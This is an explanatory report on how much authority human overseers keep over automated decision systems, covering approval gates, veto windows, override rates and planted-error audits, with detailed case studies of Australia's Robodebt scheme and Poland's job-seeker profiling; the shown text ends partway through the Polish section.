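# How much decision authority human overseers retain when automated systems decide

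## Recording an objection, stopping a decision and deciding

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning a person to monitor a computer system's decisions and step in when it gets something wrong. Public agencies and companies use such systems to assess welfare claims, rank job applicants, flag tumours on scans and estimate whether a suspect will reoffend. They often make a caseworker, recruiter, doctor or officer responsible for the result. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

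*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring a system and intervening where necessary. Its examples of intervention range from flagging a case to correcting an output to halting the whole process. These differ in how much of the outcome the overseer still determines, because flagging a case only informs someone else, while halting the process changes what happens next.

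Here, an overseer is anyone whose job is to watch over a system's decisions, whatever powers they have. In a recording role, the overseer can log or voice disagreement but cannot change or stop the decision. In a halting role, the overseer can stop a decision, or the whole system, before the decision takes effect. In a deciding role, the overseer can replace the system's decision with their own.

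The grading of British school exams in 2020 is a clear example of oversight limited to recording objections. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise GCSE and A-level grades based on each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

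A quick test of any such arrangement is to ask what happens if the overseer does nothing, perhaps because they are on leave or overloaded. If the overseer can only record an objection, the decision takes effect whether or not they object. If the overseer can stop or make the decision, the result depends on whether the system uses an approval gate or a veto window. An approval gate holds the decision until a person approves it, while a veto window lets it take effect unless a person stops it in time.

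| Arrangement | If the overseer does nothing | If the overseer objects |
|---|---|---|
| Recording role | The decision takes effect | The decision takes effect, with a note on file |
| Halting role, veto window | The decision takes effect when time runs out | The decision does not take effect |
| Halting role, approval gate | The case waits | The decision does not take effect |
| Deciding role, veto window | The decision takes effect when time runs out | The overseer's own decision takes effect |
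| Deciding role, approval gate | The case waits | The overseer's own decision takes effect |

The power to stop a decision is also more useful in some cases than in others. If an overseer stops an order to recover a debt, the person keeps their money. But a claimant who was wrongly refused a new benefit still goes without it after the refusal is stopped, until somebody makes another decision.

### Approval gates and veto windows

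Engineers have usually treated required human approval and a time-limited human veto as adjacent levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) was meant to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. Its scale places the two arrangements one step apart in machine authority. At level 5, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

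Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the scale moves from one kind of human role to another here without marking the change. Their test is whether a decision would still be made without the human's contribution. At level 5 it would not, so the human is a necessary part of the process. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive, and engineers call it "human in the loop". At level 6 the decision would still be made, and the human can only correct it from outside ("human on the loop"). Baum and Laux compare the approver to a gate and the person with a veto to a switch.

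Under this test, a mandatory sign-off is still a gate even when it has become routine, because the output has no effect without it. Someone who watches during a veto window and deliberately lets a decision pass makes no causal difference to that decision, but Baum and Laux do not consider the watching pointless, because the person would have vetoed a bad decision. Someone who can only record an objection has neither role in the current case, since the decision is issued without them and they cannot prevent or change it.

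A sceptic could object that the difference in kind between approving and vetoing matters little in practice, since a bored official who approves every file produces the same decisions as one who never vetoes any. Baum and Laux concede most of this. They argue that a person who clicks "approve" without judgement is in the loop but oversees nothing, and that a well-prepared person with a veto may protect people better. They even reserve the word "oversight" for the corrective position, which is narrower than ordinary usage, where a caseworker who must countersign is also an overseer.

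The difference between a gate and a veto window appears, however, when the overseer doesn't read every file. If the overseer has time for only 600 files out of 1,000, a gate leaves 400 people waiting, while a veto window lets 400 decisions take effect unread. Applicants and managers see the queue and complain about it, but unread decisions look the same as read ones. That seems enough to call the difference one of kind, although a queue also puts pressure on the overseer to approve files without opening them. The gate then has its own drawback, because it produces an oversight record (a log, signature or form stating that a person reviewed the decision) for every file that goes through, even if nobody read it.

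Reviewers can stop a decision only if they see it before it takes effect, even if that is hours after the system produced it. If an agency holds back a day's decisions until someone has reviewed them, Baum and Laux count the review as intervention in time. If someone reads the logs every Friday, after the letters have gone out, they can only change future decisions, by adjusting settings or having the system retrained. The EDPS similarly warns that when staff review a sample of outputs after the agency has acted on them, the harm may already have happened and errors outside the sample may go unnoticed.

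Some decisions are too fast for either kind of review. Nobody can veto emergency braking, but somebody can set its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux treat as a further form of corrective control. The same driver might confirm every lane change, have a veto over the car's choice of route and have no say at the moment of emergency braking. Control therefore has to be assessed for each decision rather than for the system as a whole.

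The power to record an objection is most useful when someone else can act on it later. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight in layers: real-time overseers deal with single outputs, developers watch aggregate behaviour, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. A real-time overseer who cannot fix a problem can flag it to the developers, who can. The objection comes too late for the person whose case prompted it, but it may help people in later cases.

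### Formal and real authority

Rules about gates and windows set what an overseer may do, but whether the overseer does it depends heavily on what they know. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this, which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that they cannot tell apart without investigating. The superior learns what every project would yield with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability by working harder. At least one project is bad enough that neither wants to choose without information. An informed superior takes the project she likes best. An uninformed superior accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, because their interests overlap enough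 to make it better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they choose no project.

The superior therefore decides in a share E of cases, despite having formal authority over all of them. The subordinate decides in a share (1 − E)e, and nobody decides in the remaining (1 − E)(1 − e). With E at 0.3 and e at 0.5, the three shares are 30%, 35% and 35%.

The same reasoning can be applied with an overseer as the superior and an automated system as the subordinate. A system almost always produces an answer, so by analogy e is close to 1. Almost no cases remain in which nothing happens, and the share of decisions the overseer really makes is about E. If E is again 0.3, the system has real authority over about 70% of decisions, even though the overseer has the right to reverse any of them.

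The model also suggests why E might be low. B is the value of the best project to the superior, and α is the probability that the subordinate's favourite project is also the superior's. The superior investigates until the marginal cost of more effort equals (1 − αe)B. When e is close to 1, this is roughly (1 − α)B, which shrinks towards zero as the system's answers come to match what the overseer would have chosen. So an overseer who checks a reliable system less over time may be responding sensibly to the shrinking benefit of checking. This is a harder problem for the designers of oversight than automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without looking for evidence against it, because training people out of the bias would leave the incentive unchanged.

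Overload has the same effect, since a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each. So does urgency. Aghion and Tirole show that a shorter deadline makes the superior investigate less thoroughly, and that if her interests overlap enough with the subordinate's, she approves without investigating at all. They also consider a superior who can step in only after work has begun, when doing so involves some loss. She then reverses the more harmful mistakes and lets the lesser ones stand. An overseer who reviews decisions after payments have stopped or letters have gone out is in a similar position.

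The analogy is loose in some ways that matter. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate either knows the payoffs perfectly or admits to knowing nothing, while an automated system typically produces an answer whether or not it has good grounds for one. Setting e near 1 captures how often the system answers but not how often it has good grounds. The superior's reason for deferring, that the subordinate knows better, can therefore be missing in the cases where oversight is supposed to help.

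The effect of supervision on effort does not carry over to automated systems either. A subordinate who expects the superior to interfere investigates less, so e falls as E rises, and much of the argument for leaving subordinates alone rests on this. Software does not investigate less because a caseworker reverses its decisions. Close supervision still takes time and delays decisions, but it does not reduce e, so the case for a high E is somewhat stronger than it was for the managers Aghion and Tirole had in mind.

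The largest gap between the model and human oversight is that the model's superior can always overrule. Without that power, information gives an overseer very little authority. An overseer who can only record objections might understand every case perfectly (E = 1) and still decide none of them. E is therefore best read as an upper limit on the overseer's real authority, reached only in a deciding role.

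### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, put power and information into one definition and add two conditions about the person. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold:

- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
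- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which risk is imminent and what would avert it.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can settle on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can defeat this, and so can a job so uneventful that anybody's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter who must guard against unfair rankings and also hire the strongest candidates may find the two aims pulling apart.

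Sterz and colleagues take moral responsibility to consist of the first three together. On this view, an overseer without causal power is not responsible for the harm that follows, whatever their job description. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so.

An overseer who can only record objections fails the first of these criteria. Sterz and colleagues state that a mere observer is not enough. They also exclude "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or giving input that nobody at the workplace considers. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, such as halting an entire production line.

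The line is harder to draw in an office than in a factory. Every member of staff may be able to override the system, meaning replace or reverse what it decided or recommended, but have to write a report each time. Sterz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who expect to have no good explanation may then leave the output alone. A short time limit can have a similar effect, since an override button that works for only a split second gives nobody causal power.

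Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting requires. That seems right, and it means that an overseer who can only record objections may still be somewhat effective. If a manager reads the objections promptly and usually acts on them, the person writing them has a fair amount of indirect causal power.

Recording objections may itself do harm if nobody acts on them. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a position paper on military uses of AI research, argue that documenting "due consideration" can stand in for changing a decision, because the people involved feel they have done their duty. The mechanism is plausible, but their support for it is a toy model in which the harm prevented depends on documentation multiplied by enforceability. With their default of six actors in the chain, enforceability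 is about 13% without a veto, and they set it to 100% with a veto. The conclusion is built into these assumptions, so support for the argument has to come from actual cases.

### Why an override rate does not measure authority

Failures of these conditions compound. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and the overseer never objects to a correct one. If the overseer notices 60% of the wrong decisions, or 30, and acts on half of those, they act on only 15 of the 50.

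An overseer who can halt decisions keeps 15 wrong ones from taking effect, and another 35 go through. If the same person, working just as diligently, can only record objections, they write 15 objections but correct nothing unless someone with power acts on the record before the decision takes effect. If that happens for one objection in five, 3 wrong decisions are corrected.

These outcomes look the same in the log, which shows 15 disagreements in 1,000 decisions, or 1.5%, in each case. A much better system that made only 15 errors, with an overseer who caught them all, would also produce a rate of 1.5%.

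| Situation | Wrong decisions | Objections | Corrected | Left standing | Logged disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting role | 50 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Recording role, nobody acts on the record | 50 | 15 | 0 | 50 | 1.5% |
| Recording role, one objection in five acted on in time | 50 | 15 | 3 | 47 | 1.5% |
| Halting role, better system, every error caught | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 1.5% |

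An override rate, the share of a system's outputs that overseers override, depends on both the quality of the system and the vigilance of the overseer, so it cannot measure either one alone. In Aghion and Tirole's notation, when the system always answers, the superior overrules it in a share E(1 − α) of cases, where E is the probability that she is informed and 1 − α the probability that she then disagrees. If E stands for the share of errors that the overseer notices and acts on, the first row is 0.3 × 0.05 and the last is 1 × 0.015, and both equal 0.015. If an organisation counts logged objections as overrides, the rate does not show whether the objections changed anything either.

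Real figures have the same defect. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers exercised their own judgement. The figure is consistent with both readings. Officers would override 5% of recommendations if they corrected every mistake of a system that was wrong 5% of the time, or a third of the mistakes of a system that was wrong 15% of the time. The 5% could also include correct assessments that officers overruled.

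Counting reversals can even mislead about the direction of influence. Aghion and Tirole noted that anyone measuring authority by how often a superior overrules subordinates must correct for self-censorship, since subordinates stop proposing what they know she will reject. A powerful superior may therefore reverse few decisions. Similarly, if an agency retuned its software until staff stopped objecting, a falling override rate would be a sign of the staff's influence, but the rate would also fall if staff had given up objecting.

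### Planting known errors

One solution is to insert errors and keep a record of how many there are and where. Airports do this with software called threat image projection, which adds fictional weapons and other prohibited items to X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable moments. It checks whether the screener reacts and gives immediate feedback. The EDPS recommends the technique as a model for keeping other overseers alert. It can also measure how often overseers catch errors.

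Suppose an agency adds 100 wrong decisions to the stream from the example, with a safeguard at the last step so that none of them affects a real person. The overseer from the first row objects to about 30 of them, and the overseer with the better system objects to all 100. The agency can then estimate each system's true error rate by dividing the ordinary disagreement rate by the catch rate, which is the share of planted errors the overseer objects to. This gives 1.5% / 0.3 = 5% for the first system and 1.5% / 1 = 1.5% for the better one. The estimate is rough because, with 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 30% is compatible with a true catch rate from about 21% to 39%, which puts the first system's error rate between about 3.8% and 7.1%.

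To distinguish the halting role from the recording role, we also have to follow each planted decision to its final outcome. Thirty of these decisions drew an objection. An overseer who can halt decisions stops all 30 before they reach the safeguard, while one who can only record objections stops none, though about 6 are stopped if someone acts on one objection in five.

Researchers can also measure whether overseers notice an error separately from whether they act on it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts score 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI system's scores in view. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had altered some of its scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts rated how far they agreed with each AI score and, as a separate step, could revise their own. Their agreement ratings distinguished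 the 26 usable planted errors from sound scores with an AUC of 0.77, which means that a randomly chosen planted error drew less agreement than a randomly chosen sound score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dong and colleagues separately measured whether the revised scores drifted towards the planted ones. An office could use the same design by asking staff to rate each decision privately as well as respond to it officially. Comparing the two would show how many errors staff notice but let through.

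Planted errors also have drawbacks as a test of overseers. Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of the 34 they made, because the experts did not clearly agree on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. The fictional threats used to test baggage screeners vary considerably in difficulty and do not always look realistic, so screeners may detect them at a different rate from real threats. People also detect rare targets less well than common ones, so an audit that plants many errors in one week will probably overstate the share of errors that overseers normally catch.

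Another option is to wait and see which errors surface. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns companies that use AI in their own research, proposes recording whether each defect in AI-generated work was found during review, after review but before release, or only after release. In the worked example, this would show that the overseer found 15 errors and that the review missed up to 35 that surfaced later. A bug in released software tends to be noticed when something breaks, but a claimant who is wrongly refused may never appeal, and then the error is never counted.

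## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the objections that did not stop it

Some wrong decisions come to light because people appeal. In Australia, hundreds of welfare recipients challenged debts that a government system had calculated. Tribunal members kept finding the same error, but the government went on using the calculation for years.

Robodebt is the popular name for that system. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, used it from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim money from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. Before the launch, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, warned that the method might conflict with the legislation. Many others later objected in writing, but almost none could stop the scheme.

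The main account is the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission report's overview, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* condenses its chapters.

### A year's pay divided by 26

Australian law bases income support on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when earnings are low. The tax office's figures from employers covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt relied on income averaging. It divided the total evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income in each.

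Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights of work, and claims benefits in the other 13. They declare everything correctly.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay the person declared | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay the system assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent under-reporting | None | A$1,000 |

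A hypothetical benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone with no earnings is entitled to the full A$500, while someone earning A$1,000 is entitled to A$50. If the system assumes that a person earned A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights without work, it calculates an overpayment of A$450 per fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. The scheme's 10% penalty raises the claimed debt to A$6,435, although the person owes nothing.

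Averaging gives the right answer for someone on a steady wage. Human Services had occasionally used it before, usually when the recipient agreed that their pay had been regular. But when the department compared averaged debts with manual calculations in 2014, just over 95% of the debts differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

### The checks that Robodebt removed

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records could only prompt a review by a compliance officer. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. This was an approval gate because no debt existed until an officer established it.

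Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy and raised a debt if they did not. A debt no longer needed a person's approval before it was raised, and it was left to the supposed debtor to object. Recipients might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

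Many recipients did not know they had anything to veto. Letters went to old addresses, and about 60% of people in the 2015 pilots did not respond. Others logged on and confirmed their annual income total, which was correct, but were not warned that the system would average it. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. The Royal Commission reported that 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

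Automation is only part of the explanation. From July 2015, the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on averaging. In early 2017, the Human Services minister, Alan Tudge, put a manual step back into the online process before any averaged calculation. Caseworkers still had to apply the unlawful averaging formula, so their involvement slowed the production of unlawful debts but did not prevent it.

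### Frontline staff

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer during the manual phase, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 that staff were being asked to "ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). She then took her concern to an assistant director and a director. So a person handled each file, but the instructions kept that person from using evidence in it that no debt existed.

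On 25 January 2017 the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that the way the department assessed income had not changed. Taylor emailed Campbell that it had changed dramatically within 18 months. The Attorney-General's Department dates Taylor's email to the same day, while Macdonald dates it to February. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with the concerns, and Taylor retired that July, as The Canberra Times reported.

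Luke Baker, who reviewed decisions for the agency until 2017, told the commission that he could see no rationale for how the debts arose. Bannister reports in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that managers responded to staff concerns by saying "over and over" that the system was working as intended. Other employees gave evidence only anonymously because they feared repercussions, according to Johnson (2023). Some staff probably had doubts they never wrote down.

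### Lawyers and policy officials

The objections from Social Services came earlier and reached more senior people. In late 2014 its in-house lawyers advised that a debt based on averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation, and its policy staff agreed. In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager, strongly advised against the plan in an email to Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary. Wilson shared the concern and raised it with Human Services.

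The lawyers' objections mainly changed the plan's wording, in effect by showing the officials behind it which words would attract attention. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, removed the references to averaging and to new legislation from a draft brief for the ministers. After further exchanges, the version that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed on 20 February 2015 did mention a need for legislative change. The cabinet submission that followed did not mention averaging. It stated that legislation was not required and that the department would not change how it assessed income. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

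Later legal doubts did not stop the scheme either. The Department of Human Services had never obtained legal advice on using income averaging in Robodebt, and in January 2017 its acting head asked for some. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on the request because the advice might reveal to the Ombudsman that the scheme was unlawful. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was impermissible. The department did not have the opinion finalised or act on it.

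### The Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates federal agencies and can recommend changes but not impose them. The office opened an investigation into Robodebt in January 2017, after many complaints and press coverage. On 16 January its staff met officials from both departments. The Social Services officials knew about the 2014 legal advice but did not mention it.

When the Ombudsman's office pressed for earlier advice, Social Services handed it over with a newer in-house opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort". Officials explained the contradiction between the two by claiming that Human Services had since changed the plan to let recipients correct the figures, but the plan had always included that opportunity. The New Daily (2023) reported that Louise Macleod, a senior assistant Ombudsman, later saw emails about the scheme's possible illegality that Human Services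 had never given her office.

Human Services officials also contributed to the text of the Ombudsman's April 2017 report. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) reports that Jason McNamara, a former senior official, readily admitted trying to influence it. The Ombudsman's report criticised many practical failings but concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. The Ombudsman's office had drafted a passage on legality but left it out.

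Ministers then cited the report against journalists, opposition politicians, academics and a critical Senate committee. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", as The Canberra Times reported, because it helped the scheme's defenders deflect criticism. After April 2017, critics could no longer say that no independent body had examined Robodebt, even though the investigation had not resolved the main legal question.

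Giving the Ombudsman the power to halt the scheme might not have helped, because an Ombudsman who accepts that a system is lawful has no reason to stop it. The Ombudsman also did not take steps that were available, such as publishing the doubts about the scheme's legality. The office raised legality again in 2018, but Human Services dissuaded it from mentioning the subject in its 2019 follow-up report.

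### Tribunal members and single debts

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had far more power, but only over the case in front of them. They could set aside a person's debt and direct the department to recalculate it from proper evidence. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that raising debts by averaging was unlawful, and he ruled the same way in four more cases that year.

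The Royal Commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate, according to The Canberra Times. In another 114 cases members accepted averaging, though without considering the legal provisions that might rule it out. The tribunal therefore rejected averaging in 79% of these 545 cases. (Bill Shorten, the minister responsible in 2023, gave a slightly lower count of 424 adverse cases in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.)

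Human Services neither appealed to the tribunal's higher tier, where the rulings would have become public, nor stopped averaging. It carried out the tribunal's directions in each case but otherwise ignored the reasoning. The rulings came from private hearings and were unpublished, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that even Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the debts.

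In this report's terms, tribunal members had a deciding role over each debt before them but only a recording role over the method that produced it. The government eventually refunded about 381,000 people, roughly 880 for every ruling against the department. If the department lost a case, it lost one debt, but an appeal could have led to a public ruling that threatened all the others. Given these incentives, a few hundred more defeats would probably have made little difference.

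Carney's appointment was not renewed when it ended in 2017. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. In 2018 Carney published an article setting out the legal case against averaging. The article and another tribunal ruling prompted Social Services to commission the Clayton Utz opinion. Carney's reasoning had now reached officials who could act on the whole scheme, but they left the opinion in draft.

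### The Federal Court and the end of averaging

According to the Royal Commission, it took two Federal Court applications in 2019 to change the government's position. The first came from a recipient named Masterton. In March, government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish that she owed a debt. The department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping this would end the case, but also took steps to get advice from the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer.

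Deanna Amato brought the second case. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, reported in its *Explainer* (2019) that the department had raised a debt of A$2,754 against her while writing to an old address. She found out when it took her entire tax refund of A$1,709. In September 2019, as the court action approached, the department wiped the debt, according to InnovationAus, but this time the case went ahead. That month the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not show that someone owed money unless further evidence showed their income was steady.

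On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged data. Eight days later the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The orders declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that Amato owed a debt, according to the Ombudsman's 2021 report, quoted in barnoldlaw (2021).

On its face, that declaration covered only one person, as Carney's rulings had. It also came after the announcement, so it cannot have stopped averaging. More plausibly, averaging stopped because ministers faced the prospect of a public judgment that other recipients could use, and had advice from a lawyer they could not easily ignore. A declaration about debts beyond Amato's came only with the class action settlement in 2021. With some qualifications, it treated decisions that relied solely on averaging as invalid, as Level 27 Chambers explains.

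Ministers and senior officials had the power to end the scheme throughout. The litigation mattered because it made them use it.

### Refunds, settlements and inquiries

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose a central claim in the class action that recipients had begun on the day of the November announcement. The government then promised to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which is higher than the number refunded, presumably because many people received demands but did not pay them. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, but only for some members of the class.

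A Senate committee called for a Royal Commission in its report *Accountability and justice* (Parliament of Australia, 2022), and a new government established one that August. Disciplinary inquiries into 16 people followed the commission's report (Australian Public Service Commission, *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce*, 2024). They found that Campbell had breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times and that Renee Leon, her successor at Human Services, had breached it 13 times (The New Daily, 2024). One finding was that Campbell had caused averaging to resume in August 2017, after a partial pause, when she knew or should have known that the debts might be wrong.

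The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to act. It reconsidered after its inspector found that its head had engaged in misconduct in managing a conflict of interest. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct as defined by statute, which is not a criminal conviction. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The commission referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions from its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

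### How ministers and officials explained themselves

While the scheme was running, its defenders said that averaging was an old practice, used only as a last resort when recipients had not supplied better information. Two of the officials who designed the scheme told the Royal Commission that they had believed the department had always calculated debts this way. Neither was a lawyer, and the commission found no evidence that they knew in 2014 that Robodebt's use of averaging was unlawful.

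Morrison testified that officials had described averaging to him as established practice, but the commission rejected his testimony as untrue. Campbell agreed that the cabinet submission was likely to mislead and called her failure to correct it an oversight. The commission concluded that she had known it was misleading and stayed silent. It accepted that Tudge believed a cabinet decision bound him to carry out the scheme, but pointed out that he could still have investigated the problems and raised them with a senior colleague.

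Several ministers explained that they had relied on others to check whether the scheme was lawful. Christian Porter, who was acting minister at the height of the criticism, assumed that the cabinet process had dealt with legality. Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services in 2015, relied on the assurance in the cabinet submission, and the commission found that she was entitled to. Later ministers relied on the Ombudsman, who had relied on what the departments told him. Officials had removed the lawyers' objection from the submission, so a minister could approve an unlawful scheme in good faith.

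### What the written objections were worth

The internal objections did almost nothing to stop Robodebt. Income averaging ended five years after the first legal advice. The tribunal rulings at least helped the people who had appealed.

The objections became much more useful once an inquiry could compel people to produce them, because they were evidence that officials had known about the legal problem. Such knowledge is hard to prove without written records. The Royal Commission's case against Wilson, for example, rested on what she had told the Ombudsman about the 2014 advice and what she had left out.

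| Objection | Date | Effect at the time | Time until the Royal Commission reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Services' legal advice | Late 2014 | Officials changed the wording of the proposal | About 8½ years |
| Taylor's first warnings | Early 2016 | None on the method | About 7½ years |
| Carney's first ruling | March 2017 | Relief in one case | Over 6 years |
| Clayton Utz's draft opinion | August 2018 | None | Almost 5 years |

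The corruption findings came in March 2026, more than 11 years after the first advice. Using the record also required the government to produce over 958,000 documents and the commission to hear 115 witnesses. An ordinary recipient disputing a debt of A$2,754 could not have obtained that material.

Even then the record had gaps. Officials from the two departments discussed the proposal in October 2014 without taking minutes. A draft brief to Campbell on the disappointing pilot results was never sent, at least in writing. When Withnell emailed Social Services' objections to two colleagues in January 2015, he wrote "DO NOT FORWARD" in the message. If officials expect that written objections may later be used as evidence against them, some will put fewer objections in writing or keep those they receive from being passed on.

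Many of the Royal Commission's recommendations are meant to get recorded information to someone who can act on it. Cabinet proposals would have to include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. Departments would have three months either to finalise a draft legal opinion or to document why they had not. The secretary of Social Services would hear about significant tribunal rulings, and the tribunal's successor would publish important first-tier decisions on social security. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1* describes a bill that would add a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman.

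Taylor's warning reached the head of the department, so better delivery of warnings would not have been enough in her case. A recommendation on debt recovery goes further. It would require staff to pause recovery while a person disputes the debt, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. The debtor's objection would then stop the money from being taken, whether or not anyone senior agreed with it. This would still not protect people who, like Amato, did not know they had a debt to dispute.

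## Polish and British caseworkers who must justify disagreeing

Caseworkers in Polish job centres formally had far more power than Robodebt's caseworkers, who had to apply the averaging formula whether or not they agreed with it. From 2014 to 2019, a computer system sorted Poland's registered job seekers into three groups that determined what help they could get. Caseworkers could change any result, but according to early figures they changed fewer than 1% of them.

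Polish caseworkers could replace the system's answer with their own, but this took extra work because they had to type a justification, which accepting the answer did not require. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a similar rule for caseworkers who reject the recommendations of a tool that proposes action against migrants.

### How 24 answers determined a job seeker's options

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that in 2011 fewer than 13% of registered job seekers in Poland got a place on any employment programme, such as training or subsidised work. The law gave priority to groups that together made up about 90% of the unemployed, so local job centres largely chose whom to help. The labour ministry wanted more control over those choices. It could not give the centres orders, because Poland had decentralised them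 in 2000, but it could propose laws and supply the software.

The software used 24 data points. It took eight from a person's existing file, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment. A caseworker entered the other 16 during an interview, choosing from fixed lists of answers. Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people the ministry considered harder to employ. The software grouped the points into two categories, distance from finding a job and readiness to take one, and weighted them. It compared the result with fixed cut-offs and recommended one of three profiles.

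The table shows what each profile meant. The shares are those given by HIIG, a research institute in Berlin.

| Profile | Share of job seekers | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I (closest to finding work) | 2% | Job placement, and some other services if the office saw a reason |
| II | 65% | The widest range, including training and subsidised work, with penalties for not cooperating |
| III (furthest from finding work) | 33% | No regular programmes, only optional or outsourced ones where they existed |

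People in profile III did not have to look for work, but they were cut off from most of the help. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, many of them had a chronic disease, a disability or an addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. At one office, caseworkers saw people in profile II as often as once a week and some of those in profile III only twice a year.

The caseworker was the main safeguard against a wrong profile, because job seekers could do little about one themselves. The 2014 law gave them no right to learn how the system had assessed them or to appeal, although some complained through the administrative courts. One man told researchers that he did not know which profile he had or what the profiles were.

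### Why caseworkers changed so few results

Caseworkers overrode the system in 0.58% of cases, according to a letter that the ministry sent to job centre directors in 2015. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) cites the letter, and AlgorithmWatch reports the figure as just under 1 in 100. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, drawing on later research, put the rate below 4%, so it may have risen over time.

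The same letter stated that 49.3% of caseworkers had changed a profile at least once, so they evidently knew they could. In 2014 Poland had 234 registered job seekers for every caseworker. If each job seeker went through the process once, 0.58% would be one or two changes per caseworker.

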